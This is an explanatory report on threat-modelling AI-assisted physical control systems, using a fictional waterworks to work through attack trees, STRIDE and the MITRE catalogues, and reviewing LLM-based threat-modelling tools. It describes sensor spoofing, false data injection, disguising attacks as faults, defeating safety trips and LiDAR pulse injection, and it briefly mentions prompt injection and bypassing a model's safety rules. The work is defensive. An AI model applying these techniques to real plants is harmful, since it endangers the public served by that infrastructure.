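# Threat modelling for AI systems that sense and control physical processes

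## How AI enters physical control, and what an attacker can reach

A cyber-physical system is a set of computers, sensors and actuators that together measure and change a physical process. Water treatment plants, power grids, factory robots and self-driving cars are examples. In industry, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT, which handles documents, email and accounts. Statistical models have helped run such equipment for many years. Machine-learning models are now used to predict breakdowns, advise operators and, in some installations, choose machine settings. Threat modelling means identifying in advance who might attack such a system, where they could get in and what physical harm could follow.

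### The control loop

A small fictional waterworks adds chlorine to drinking water. The process is the water in the tank, with the chlorine dissolved in it. One sensor measures the chlorine concentration and another measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC) takes both readings once a minute. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and drives equipment. The program, called the control logic, compares the chlorine reading with a target value, the set-point. If the set-point is 1.2 mg/L and the reading is 0.9 mg/L, the PLC raises the dose. A dosing pump carries out the command. Devices that do this are called actuators. The chlorine concentration then rises, and the PLC uses the new sensor reading in its next comparison a minute later.

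The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes this as a closed loop because the output of the process feeds back into the controller's input. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the set-point for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. In the waterworks' outer loop, a cloud decision service (a remotely hosted AI model whose outputs set, approve or recommend physical actions) sends the PLC a new chlorine set-point every 15 minutes. The PLC accepts only values from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L.

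Operators follow all this on a display, or human-machine interface (HMI), where they see readings and alarms and give commands. The display can show only what the sensors and the PLC report, so operators have no other way to check the water unless somebody takes a sample by hand.

The last part is the safety trip, which stops equipment when a measurement passes a fixed danger limit. At the waterworks, it stops chlorine dosing at 3.0 mg/L to prevent water above 4.0 mg/L from leaving the plant. NIST explains that engineers historically kept safety systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that they would still work if the control system failed. Some newer products combine the two. The waterworks also combines them, running the trip on the same PLC and using the same chlorine sensor. If that sensor reads 0.9 mg/L when the water actually contains 3.5 mg/L, the PLC adds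 more chlorine and the trip does not activate, even though all the control logic is working as intended.

### Where AI sits

Engineers commonly sort industrial networks by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical equipment up to the business network. The most useful map of AI across these levels comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies. An outline of that map follows.

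| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator displays and control software for one process | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
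| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Enterprise IT | Language models and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models mostly run at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, and agents, which take actions on their own, mostly run in the business network and may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners want language models kept away from the levels where mistakes are most dangerous, because such models can make up plausible falsehoods and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

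The table is a good guide to where a model runs. A threat modeller also needs to know what its output can move, and on that the ladder can mislead. No row describes a remote model that sets the target for a controller, which is just what the waterworks has. Its cloud model runs outside the plant altogether, yet four times an hour its number lands in a Level 1 device. A maintenance model at Level 3 sits much closer to the pumps and has less power over them, at least while the people who read its recommendations still check them. (CISA and its partners doubt that they always will, since heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills that operators need to run equipment by hand.)

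The waterworks' design is plausible. NIST describes industrial internet architectures in which enterprise software issues control commands and a platform, which may be in the cloud, forwards them to the equipment. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and cloud services in the next edition of the agency's own guide.

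### Threats, faults and physical harm

NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its people or its assets through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Many OT protocols, for instance, have no authentication at any level, so a controller cannot tell who sent a command.

NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Causing an effect matters a great deal for a physical plant. The tip of the chlorine probe is on the waterworks' boundary, so a person who can change what the probe touches can cause an effect without entering the system.

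A threat model combines these pieces. NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. For a plant, the model has to trace an attack beyond control of the server to a physical loss, such as water leaving the plant above 4.0 mg/L.

That requirement involves both security and safety, which ordinary speech tends to blur. CISA and its partners use "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. By "safety" they always mean functional safety, the correct working of the systems that keep physical equipment from hurting people or damaging property. Either can fail without the other. Stealing a plant's network diagrams breaches security but doesn't itself harm anyone, while a chlorine sensor that drifts with age can endanger customers without any attack. The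 two can also conflict. A strict login rule may keep intruders off the operator display but also lock out an operator in an emergency. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

Besides adversaries, NIST lists accidental threat sources (an operator types 100 instead of 10 as a set-point), structural ones such as worn-out hardware, and environmental ones such as floods. An attacker should not be modelled as another source of random faults with its own failure rate, because an attacker chooses the target. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives a simple example in which one random fault strikes a network of *n* devices, so each device has a 1/*n* chance of being hit. In a plant with 200 devices, that chance is 0.5% for the chlorine sensor, whereas an attacker who has studied the plant can target the sensor directly.

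The same reasoning undermines redundancy, a standard remedy for sensor failure. If each of two chlorine sensors fails on a given day with probability 1 in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 1 in 1,000,000. That calculation doesn't hold for an attack, because a trick that fools one sensor will probably fool an identical one beside it. NIST notes that redundancy may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack.

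A broken sensor usually sends the same wrong reading to every device. According to the graph-theory survey, an attacker can send different readings to different neighbouring devices when they communicate over separate point-to-point links. At the waterworks, an attacker could send 0.9 mg/L to the PLC so that it keeps dosing, and 1.2 mg/L to the operator display to reassure the operator.

An attacker may also disguise an attack as a fault. According to *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023), adversaries can mimic the behaviour of faults or coordinate several at once, which makes attacks and faults hard to tell apart from measurements alone, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. Suppose an attacker makes the chlorine sensor read 0.5 mg/L too low. A technician compares it with a hand sample, concludes that the sensor has drifted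 and recalibrates it upwards by 0.5 mg/L. When the attacker stops, the recalibrated sensor reads 0.5 mg/L too high and the PLC starts to under-dose the water.

### What office-IT threat models miss

Most published threat-modelling methods were developed for software and office networks. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) reviewed 15 papers and found that even research on physical systems relies on models built for IT. Of the eleven papers that used a particular method, four chose STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts apply STRIDE to a data-flow diagram, which shows which components send data to which. Huang and colleagues object that it is sometimes impossible to draw an accurate data-flow diagram of a physical system, and that the harm from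 an attack goes beyond anything on the checklist. Their objection is persuasive, although the review was small and searched for its key terms only in titles.

A data-flow diagram of the waterworks would have an arrow from the sensor to the PLC and another from the PLC to the pump. It would omit the link from the pump back to the sensor, which closes the control loop, because that link carries chlorinated water rather than data.

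An attacker can also cause a false reading without breaking into the system. Huang and colleagues cite work by Köhler and others showing that an attacker can wirelessly disrupt a common fast-charging system for electric vehicles, ending the charging session of one car or a whole fleet. NIST lists radio interference among the physical vulnerabilities of OT hardware, though mostly as a cause of disruption and damage. An attacker who shapes the interference so that a sensor reports a believable wrong value poses a different problem, because the network then carries the false value to the controller, with encryption protecting it on the way.

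NIST also ranks priorities differently for OT, putting safety first, then integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. An attacker who alters a few of a waterworks' chlorine measurements may do much more harm than one who reads a full day of them. Some information is still worth keeping secret. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents as highly valuable to adversaries. An attacker can use them to work out which sensor to target.

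Defenders of OT have fewer options than defenders of office IT once they suspect an attack. An administrator can take an office server off the network, reboot it and patch it the same afternoon. According to NIST, OT owners often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and owner need to test an update thoroughly before installing it. Older equipment may never receive a patch. Shutting down a waterworks would protect its customers from excess chlorine but leave them without water, and running it by hand is hard to sustain. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to an industry coalition's report that The IT Nerd (2026) cites in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

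Equipment that is hard to change also stays in place longer, often 10 to 15 years by NIST's estimate, compared with three to five for office IT. Huang and colleagues point out that designers usually do their threat modelling early, so the threats may have changed by the time a complex plant opens. A cloud model worsens the mismatch because its provider can replace it between one set-point and the next, while the PLC that carries out its commands may be a decade old.

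Huang and colleagues argue that plant owners should not trust an air gap, which isolates the control network from all other networks, to keep attackers out. They describe a six-month intrusion adapted from one author's professional experience. The attackers broke into the office network in January and reached an isolated control network in March through an engineer's USB stick. They suppressed its alarms in May and manipulated field equipment in June. The waterworks has no air gap in any case, because its set-points come from the cloud.

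Attacks on physical systems often degrade service gradually before it fails, as Huang and colleagues note, which gives defenders time to step in. For example, the concentration in a large water tank takes a while to rise from 1.2 to 4.0 mg/L. But somebody has to notice the rise, which requires a reading they can trust.

### Three targets

An attacker who wants an AI-assisted plant to work against its purpose can target its sensors, its control logic or its cloud decision service.

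An attacker can deceive a sensor from outside the system, for example by firing laser pulses at a car's LiDAR, which measures distance with light, to make it report an obstacle that does not exist. Anyone who can get into the controller can reach the control logic. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in water, energy and other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). An intruder in the cloud decision service provider's systems could send the waterworks a set-point of 2.0 mg/L every 15 minutes, whatever the water needed, and the PLC would accept each one.

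These targets require different kinds of access. Deceiving a sensor through its physical input usually requires being near it, but no credentials. Changing control logic requires a route to the PLC, perhaps over the network or through an engineer's laptop. An attacker who controls the cloud model may be far from the plant. At the waterworks, the PLC's limit of 2.0 mg/L constrains that attacker, but it doesn't protect against a false chlorine reading. An attacker who can rewrite the control logic can also delete the limit, because it is part of that logic.

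## Describing the system and listing the attack scenarios

Many attacks on the waterworks would be a nuisance, but only a few could make it supply water with more than 4.0 mg/L of chlorine. Analysts can find those few in five steps: name the physical losses, draw the system, describe the attacker, list attack scenarios and join the scenarios in a tree. An attack scenario consists of an attacker, an entry point, a chain of effects and the resulting physical loss. The steps require different methods. A 2024 review by Huang and colleagues cites an earlier evaluation which found that no single method covers every kind of threat to a cyber-physical system.

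### Naming the losses

Analysts who use STPA-Sec first agree on the losses, which are the outcomes the owner cannot accept, and only then discuss attackers or software flaws. William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced the method in 2013 as a security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique. For the waterworks, the loss is water leaving with more than 4.0 mg/L of chlorine. A real plant would list others, such as water with too little chlorine to kill pathogens, or no water at all. Each loss needs its own analysis. A chlorine sensor that reads too high makes the PLC under-dose, which can't cause the loss in the example but could well leave pathogens alive.

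Next, the analysts go through the commands in the control loop and ask how each could lead to the loss. A command can be dangerous because a controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops it too soon or too late. At the waterworks, the PLC could order more chlorine when the water already has too much, or the trip could fail to stop the pump at 3.0 mg/L. The analysts then ask what would make a controller behave like that, especially what false information would make a dangerous command look correct. A chlorine reading that is too low would explain both failures.

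STPA-Sec works well for cases like this, in which every part works as designed and the plant still does harm. It is much less useful for working out how an attacker would get the false reading into the PLC, and it depends on people who know the process well.

Starting from a list of losses helps an owner rank the worst outcomes first. A catalogue of known attacks is ready-made and long, but it may rank threats differently. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) lists 123 threats to a platform that runs the climate in more than 30 commercial indoor farms. The theft of login credentials for a regulatory crop-tracking system scores 46 out of 50 for risk, while a false carbon dioxide reading that could raise the gas to a level dangerous to workers scores 44. A different carbon dioxide attack scores 48. An owner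 who had started with "harm to workers" at the top of a list of losses would probably not have ranked the credential theft above the false reading. Huang and colleagues recommend a consequence-driven approach because an attack on a physical system can have complicated effects in both the digital and the physical domain.

### Drawing the system

An ordinary data-flow diagram has five symbols, for outside parties, processes, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. A trust boundary marks where data or commands pass between parts that should not fully trust each other. None of the symbols represents material or energy, so the diagram leaves out the water that closes the loop.

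Elleman, Christian and Hale (2026), in *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, propose a fuller diagram. Its stores, processes and flows can hold or carry material and energy as well as data, and every element is marked as cyber, physical or both. They also add two symbols. A device is a machine that makes a process possible, such as a pump, and a link is the path that a flow takes, such as a pipe or a band of radio spectrum. Separating the link from the flow is useful because an attacker can target either one, for example by blocking a chlorine pipe or by swapping the chemical that runs through it.

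In the drawing of the waterworks, the plant sends readings up to the cloud service, which needs them to choose the set-points it sends back down.

| Connection | What passes | Trust boundary crossed | In an ordinary data-flow diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump to tank | Chlorine | None | No |
| Tank water to chlorine probe | Dissolved chlorine | Anyone who can reach the probe can change what it touches | No |
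| Surroundings to sensor and cable | Radio waves, heat, light | The air around the equipment | No |
| Chlorine sensor to PLC | One reading a minute, for both dosing and trip | Plant wiring | Yes |
| PLC to dosing pump | Commands to dose or stop | Plant wiring | Yes |
| PLC to operator display, and back | Readings and alarms; operator commands | Operator's login | Yes |
| Engineer's laptop to PLC | The project file | Laptop, which also connects elsewhere | Yes, though easy to forget because engineers seldom use it |
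| PLC to cloud service | Chlorine and level readings | Plant to internet | Yes |
| Cloud service to PLC | A set-point every 15 minutes | Internet to plant | Yes |

A PLC's project file holds its control logic and configuration. At the waterworks, it therefore contains the dosing program, the set-point limits and the safety trip.

The chlorine sensor has a single arrow, which splits inside the PLC to feed both dosing and the trip. Drawing these as two boxes, each with its own chlorine reading, would make the plant look safer than it is. This mistake is easy to make because plant documents usually describe control and protection separately and may use two names for the same signal.

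Old plants may have no reliable documents. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) reports that analysts of cyber-physical systems often find documents fragmented, outdated or missing, because the equipment lasts for decades and comes from several vendors. Somebody then has to follow the cables and pipes on foot, which is slow but can reveal a shared sensor that the drawings leave out.

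Drawing trust boundaries also takes more than putting a single line around the plant. Vakhnovskyi draws seven for the indoor farms: the building's perimeter, the control network, the local controller, the internet connection, the cloud platform, outside services such as weather feeds, and the users. Separating the controller from its network makes sense there because nine of the ten protocols that link the controllers to sensors and equipment have no authentication or encryption.

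### Describing the attacker

An attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources affect which scenarios are plausible. *Threat modelling for industrial cyber physical systems* (Jbair, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes insiders, who have some authorised access and may act for money, revenge or ego, from outsiders such as criminals and nation states. Vakhnovskyi uses four profiles: a remote attacker, an insider or technician, a supply-chain attacker who compromises a vendor or a store of AI models, and a nation state.

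Profiles like these are useful, but they mix up who the attackers are with where they attack from. A nation state can attack remotely, bribe a technician or corrupt a supplier. Filling in the four attributes separately is safer, as is allowing for attackers who pool what they have. In their 2024 review, Huang and colleagues describe a six-month intrusion in which one adversary gained access and another wrote the malware.

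Attacks on the waterworks' three targets require different knowledge and resources, as well as different access. Someone trying to deceive the chlorine sensor has to know which probe the PLC uses, but the equipment may cost very little. Vakhnovskyi puts the hardware for faking a low carbon dioxide reading in an indoor farm at about $30. Changing the project file requires the skill to write working control logic, and there are attackers who have it. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint government advisory, added guidance in July on detecting malicious changes to PLC programs. An intruder at the cloud provider may control every set-point the plant receives without knowing that the PLC rejects anything above 2.0 mg/L.

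Defenders shouldn't count on an attacker's ignorance of the system. A former employee or a stolen set of drawings could supply the details, so the waterworks model assumes that the attacker knows the layout, the limits and the trip value.

The attacker's goal determines which scenarios apply. An extortionist can get paid for halting the plant and doesn't need to poison anybody. Only someone who wants to harm or frighten customers has a reason to exceed 4.0 mg/L without setting off an alarm.

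### Listing scenarios with STRIDE

With STRIDE, an analyst asks six questions about each element of the drawing. Could somebody impersonate it (spoofing), alter it (tampering), use it and later deny having done so (repudiation), read its secrets (information disclosure), stop it working (denial of service), or gain powers through it that they should not have (elevation of privilege)? For a set-point sent from the cloud, an attacker could pose as the cloud service, change the value in transit, or stop new values arriving. If new values stop arriving, the PLC could be left with a set-point that is six hours old, and the plant's owner may never have considered what the PLC is designed to do then.

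Microsoft's original scheme applies all six threat categories to processes, but only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties. A software engineer might well draw the chlorine sensor as an outside party, since it sits at the edge of the system and supplies data. The engineer would then never ask whether anybody could tamper with it. Elleman and colleagues apply all six categories to every element. They also widen the categories, so that spoofing includes counterfeit chemicals and tampering includes mechanical sabotage. This takes much more work, since their drawing of a water treatment plant has 91 elements, which makes 546 combinations to consider.

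Vakhnovskyi's 123 threats came from 25 elements, including ten types of sensor, five types of actuator, a local controller and three cloud components. Tampering was the largest category, with 28 threats, and repudiation the smallest, with 15. The false carbon dioxide reading is on the list because the system diagram included the sensors. As at the waterworks, a reading that is falsely low makes the controller release more gas.

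Vakhnovskyi calls that attack sensor spoofing, although the sensor still measures correctly while the attacker overrides its signal on the wire. It is closer to false data injection, which alters a measurement after the sensor has produced it. Sensor spoofing, in the stricter sense, makes the sensor itself report something false by acting on its physical input or its circuitry. A protected connection between the sensor and the PLC stops false data injection but not sensor spoofing.

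STRIDE examines each element thoroughly but is poor at finding attacks that combine them. An analyst who answers all six questions for the cloud service, the PLC limit and the trip has three separate entries. The method does not show that an attacker must compromise all three together, or that a single false reading would have the same effect.

### Checking the list against catalogues of attacks

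MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of what attackers do to industrial control systems. The catalogue groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques, and ATT&CK as a whole now covers recent attacks on US water utilities. Several tactics concern the attacker's progress through the network. For example, MITRE defines Discovery as locating information to identify targets.

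Two MITRE tactics bear directly on the physical process. *Impair Process Control* (2018) covers ways of making equipment do the wrong thing, such as changing a parameter, sending an unauthorised command or reporting a false measurement. *Inhibit Response Function* covers attacks on safeguards, including suppressed alarms and altered alarm settings. It warns that protective functions are dormant most of the time, so one that an attacker has altered can look healthy. At the waterworks, a disabled trip would behave like a working one until the chlorine reached 3.0 mg/L.

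A catalogue of this kind is most useful for supplying steps that the analyst would not have thought of, and weakest on attacks that don't resemble past intrusions. Elleman and colleagues object that ATT&CK for ICS does not explicitly represent physical threats. It has no obvious entry, for example, for a person who interferes with a chlorine probe. Its categories also changed in April 2026, when MITRE added sub-techniques to the industrial catalogue (*Updates*, 2026). Vakhnovskyi's paper, from the same month, maps one threat to the technique Unauthorized Command Message, which MITRE now lists as a sub-technique of Unauthorized Message. A plant that keeps its threat model for ten years will have to redo the mapping several times.

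For the cloud model, an analyst can consult MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies that September. The same edition introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so an analyst can use it to separate laboratory results from attacks on working systems.

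Much of the recent work around MITRE ATLAS concerns software that doesn't control physical equipment. MITRE (2026) reports that its first scenarios for rehearsing attacks on AI included prompt injection against company chatbots, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a language model reads. A model that only turns tank readings into a chlorine figure can't be attacked this way because it reads no text. The ATLAS catalogue also covers physical attacks. A copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, has an entry on physical aids to an attack, such as laser pointers and light bulbs that degrade a sensor.

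Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, point out that MITRE ATLAS has no assessment steps, so an analyst still needs a procedure for applying it. They offer one based on STRIDE that replaces each category with an AI failure. Tampering becomes the poisoning of a model or its training data. This suits the waterworks well, because a cloud model trained on falsified records might output too high a chlorine dose even when no intruder is present. Elevation of privilege becomes the use of prompts to bypass a model's safety rules, which makes no sense for a model that only outputs a number. The poor fit is unsurprising, since they designed the scheme for language models and tried it on one chatbot.

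Vakhnovskyi adds attacks that traditional industrial threat models leave out. In one, the attacker writes a watering or lighting schedule whose values are all within the permitted range but together damage the crop. The waterworks equivalent would be holding a set-point of 0.5 mg/L for a week while the incoming water is unusually dirty. Vakhnovskyi derived these attacks by combining published attacks on machine learning with the physics and biology of indoor farming, so they are reasoned possibilities that have not been demonstrated.

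Here is how the main waterworks scenarios fit the three schemes.

| Scenario | STRIDE | ATT&CK for ICS | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the tank makes the probe read low | Spoofing | No close match | Physical aids that degrade sensors |
| Someone on the network lowers the reading | Tampering | Unauthorized reporting message | No close match |
| An intruder loads an altered project file | Tampering | Modify Program | No match |
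| The cloud service sends a false set-point | Spoofing or tampering | Unauthorized command message | Poisoned data or model, among others |
| Someone defeats the PLC's limit on set-points | Tampering | Modify Parameter | No match |
| Someone defeats the trip | Tampering or denial of service | Techniques under Inhibit Response Function | No match |
| Someone hides the rising chlorine from operators | Spoofing | Alarm Suppression; unauthorized reporting message | No match |

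A team that considers only the AI model worth protecting will work from the right-hand column and may spend months on poisoned data, stolen models and misleading inputs. These attacks can affect the water only through a set-point, and the PLC rejects any set-point above 2.0 mg/L. The model is the only entry point that does not, on its own, let an attacker cause the loss.

### Joining the scenarios in an attack tree

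An attack tree has the loss at its root and the attacker's individual successes at its tips. Jbair and colleagues describe how AND and OR connect the levels. Under an AND the attacker must achieve everything below it, and under an OR any one item will do. The waterworks sends out water above 4.0 mg/L only if the PLC overdoses and the trip also fails to stop it:

- **Water leaves above 4.0 mg/L** (AND)
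  - **The PLC doses too much** (OR)
    - false low chlorine reading
    - altered PLC project file
    - false cloud set-point AND PLC limit defeated
  - **The trip does not stop the dosing** (OR)
    - false low chlorine reading
    - altered PLC project file
    - trip defeated in some other way

Two items appear under both branches. To see what follows from that, write R for the false reading, F for the altered file, C for the false cloud set-point, L for the defeated limit and T for the defeated trip. The tree is then

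(R or F or (C and L)) and (R or F or T).

Pairing each item in the left bracket with each in the right gives nine combinations. "R and R" is simply R. "R and T" already contains R, so T is superfluous there, and the same goes for every other combination that includes R or F. Striking those out leaves

R or F or (C and L and T).

These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of attacker successes that together bring about the loss:

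1. {false low chlorine reading}
2. {altered PLC project file}
3. {false cloud set-point, PLC limit defeated, trip defeated}

The false reading can cause a dangerous dose by itself because dosing and the trip use the same sensor. An altered project file can too, because one file contains both the dosing program and the trip. But a false set-point from the cloud is limited to 2.0 mg/L, half the dangerous level. If the attacker also defeats that limit and asks for 5.0 mg/L, the trip stops the dosing at 3.0 mg/L because the chlorine sensor still works, so the attacker would have to defeat the trip as well.

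Had the analyst drawn the trip with a sensor of its own, the false reading would have appeared only in the left branch. The attacker would then seem to need a further success, and the plant's worst weakness would have dropped off the list of one-step attacks. (A trip that really is separate changes the cut sets for the better.)

The number of items in a cut set measures how many things an attacker must achieve, but not how hard each one is, which feasibility scoring covers. A single success that takes a year of preparation may be less worrying than three that take an afternoon. The count can also mislead when the items are not separate. If an attacker can switch off both the limit and the trip from the operator display with the same login, one stolen password achieves two of the three items, and the analyst should redraw the tree to show that.

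A tree also treats each event as either happening or not, while chlorine concentration varies continuously. Suppose the sensor reads too low by a constant error. The PLC holds the reading at the set-point, so the true concentration settles at the set-point plus the error. With a set-point of 1.2 mg/L, an error of 0.5 mg/L gives 1.7 mg/L, well below the 4.0 mg/L that must be exceeded for the loss to occur. The error has to exceed 2.8 mg/L to cause the loss. If the cloud service sends a set-point of 2.0 mg/L instead, an error of just over 2.0 mg/L is enough. The attacker might not even need to corrupt the cloud service, since its model also receives the false reading and may raise the set-point in response.

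The tree therefore needs to define "false low reading" as one that is low enough, for long enough, to raise the concentration in the water above 4.0 mg/L. Even then, the tree can't show how a false set-point reduces the sensor error needed to exceed that level. Analysts can use error-propagation graphs for effects that travel round a feedback loop.

This tree covers attacks that work through the sensors, the control logic and the cloud service. It does not cover physical intrusion, such as someone climbing in and adding chlorine by hand. Elleman and colleagues recall that in 2013 an intruder tampered with the chemical settings at a treatment plant in Chatsworth, Georgia, affecting about 400 residents. Vakhnovskyi leaves locks and fences out of the indoor-farm model, which is reasonable as long as the exclusion is written down and someone else is responsible for checking them.

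### Comparisons between methods

Researchers have mostly compared these methods without testing them. Jbair and colleagues looked at five approaches published between 2015 and 2019, two of them based on STRIDE. They concluded that most described the attacker's behaviour without rating how serious it was. The approaches were also not connected to the tools engineers use to design plants, which Jbair and colleagues give as the reason industry had not adopted them. One required considerable experience of the system under study. Jbair and colleagues' own method combines STRIDE with ATT&CK for ICS inside a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, and they applied it to a small prototype production line. Their comparison is useful as a list of features, but the researchers had a rival method to propose and did not run the five approaches on the same plant.

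Elleman and colleagues report that 53 of the 91 elements in their water plant (58%) face threats from aerial or underwater drones that would "likely remain invisible" to a traditional STRIDE analysis. The figure is based on their judgement of what such an analysis would miss, not on a second team's attempt at one. They were also looking specifically for drone attacks, and an analyst who did the same with plain STRIDE might have found some of them too.

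Counting threats is an even weaker measure, because the total depends on how finely the analyst divides the system. Splitting "the sensors" into ten types adds entries without necessarily uncovering a new way to do harm. This weakens Vakhnovskyi's claim that the total of 123 compares favourably with the 58 threats an earlier team found in precision agriculture. For the waterworks, a list of three cut sets is more useful than a list of a hundred threats that omits the shared sensor.

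A fairer test, which none of these comparisons ran, would give several teams the same plant with a known set of dangerous combinations and record how many each team found and how long it took.

### Language models as threat modellers

Threat modelling takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using large language models for parts of it. Tests of this approach measure different things, and few measure whether the model found the right threats.

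Elleman and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 go through all 91 elements and six categories of their water plant, over ten rounds of conversation with people checking the results. Midway through, two independent attempts to turn the drawing into a machine-readable description were both wrong. The researchers first blamed the model, then found that their written specification and their drawing disagreed about several control devices, and the model had reproduced the contradiction. A language model can reveal an inconsistency, but if nobody had looked, the error would have gone into the threat model in a tidy and convincing form.

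ASTRAL, the tool that Huang, Poskitt and Shar describe in their 2026 paper, reconstructs a system from incomplete drawings before looking for threats. They tested it on a heating network, a medical system and a solar installation, with ten runs for each version of the tool. When the tool had only text and no diagrams, the average number of valid trust boundaries it found fell from 5.1 to 3.9 for the heating network and from 6.5 to 3.7 for the solar installation. The drop for the medical system, from 4.8 to 4.1, was not statistically significant. With its built-in checks on, the tool produced no attack paths that the network layout made impossible.

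In the same experiment, when the researchers raised the setting that controls how random the model's output is, the number of boundaries rose from 5.1 to 7.5 for the heating network and from 4.8 to 7.9 for the medical system. Huang and colleagues suggest that randomness helps the model overcome its biases. It may, but they had no reference answer to compare with, so the extra boundaries could equally be padding. An owner who gets five boundaries from one run and eight from the next still has to inspect the plant to check them.

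They also asked 14 security practitioners to rate the tool. It averaged 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness, the lowest of the four ratings. The participants came from the first author's professional network, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured perceived value, not accuracy. One participant called the tool a strong "first-cut", which seems about right.

Grofsky (2025) compared the output of a tool, AegisShield, with experts' work on 15 case studies. The tool generated over 8,000 threats, while the experts had listed 243. Its threats were easier to read, resembled the experts' in meaning to a statistically significant degree, and matched a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue 85.4% of the time. But some resemblance is to be expected when a tool produces more than 30 threats for every one the experts listed. The high match rate is also a concern for physical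 plants, because a tool that keeps close to ATT&CK will probably miss the threats that ATT&CK omits.

A model trained specially for the job has few real threat models to learn from. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) present a tool that adds a category for attacks on AI agents to the six in STRIDE. They used about 1,200 automatically generated examples to train three models that read diagrams, holding back a sixth for testing. A good score on such a test shows that the models learned the patterns in the generated diagrams, but not that they could interpret a hand-corrected drawing of a 20-year-old pumping station.

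The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger, so the error rates are probably out of date. Newer models still need to be tested against a reference answer. A plant's owner can do this on a small scale by giving the tool a small system with known cut sets, such as the waterworks, and checking whether its output shows that dosing and the trip depend on one sensor. If the tool misses that dependency in a plant with a single PLC, the owner shouldn't rely on it to find one among hundreds of sensors.

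The real plant's drawings need more careful handling because they would help someone plan an attack. Elleman and colleagues warn that using a commercial model means sending the system description to another company's servers. They suggest removing sensitive details first, provided the simplified description still yields useful threats, or running an open model on the owner's computers. For the most sensitive plants, they say human experts may still have to do the work.

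## Sensor spoofing

A false low chlorine reading is enough to cause the loss at the waterworks, whether it comes from sensor spoofing or from false data injection. Most published experiments on sensor spoofing involve cars, robots and drones. Their success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack on a chlorine probe would succeed, but the experiments show what an attacker has to get right before a false reading causes physical harm.

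### How attackers deceive sensors

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo takes *t* seconds to return, the object is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a wall 30 m away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds. The receiver cannot distinguish its own echo from other light that arrives during the measurement (Nonaka, Matsuno et al., 2026, *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*). If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the LiDAR records a point 15 m away, where there is nothing. Detection software may classify enough of these points, in the right shape, as a car.

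Injecting points requires precise timing. A LiDAR measures one direction after another, and a false pulse appears in whichever direction the sensor is measuring when the pulse arrives, so the attacker has to know the scan pattern. Many newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which makes synchronising with them virtually impossible, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Manufacturers added this feature to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs rather than to stop attacks.

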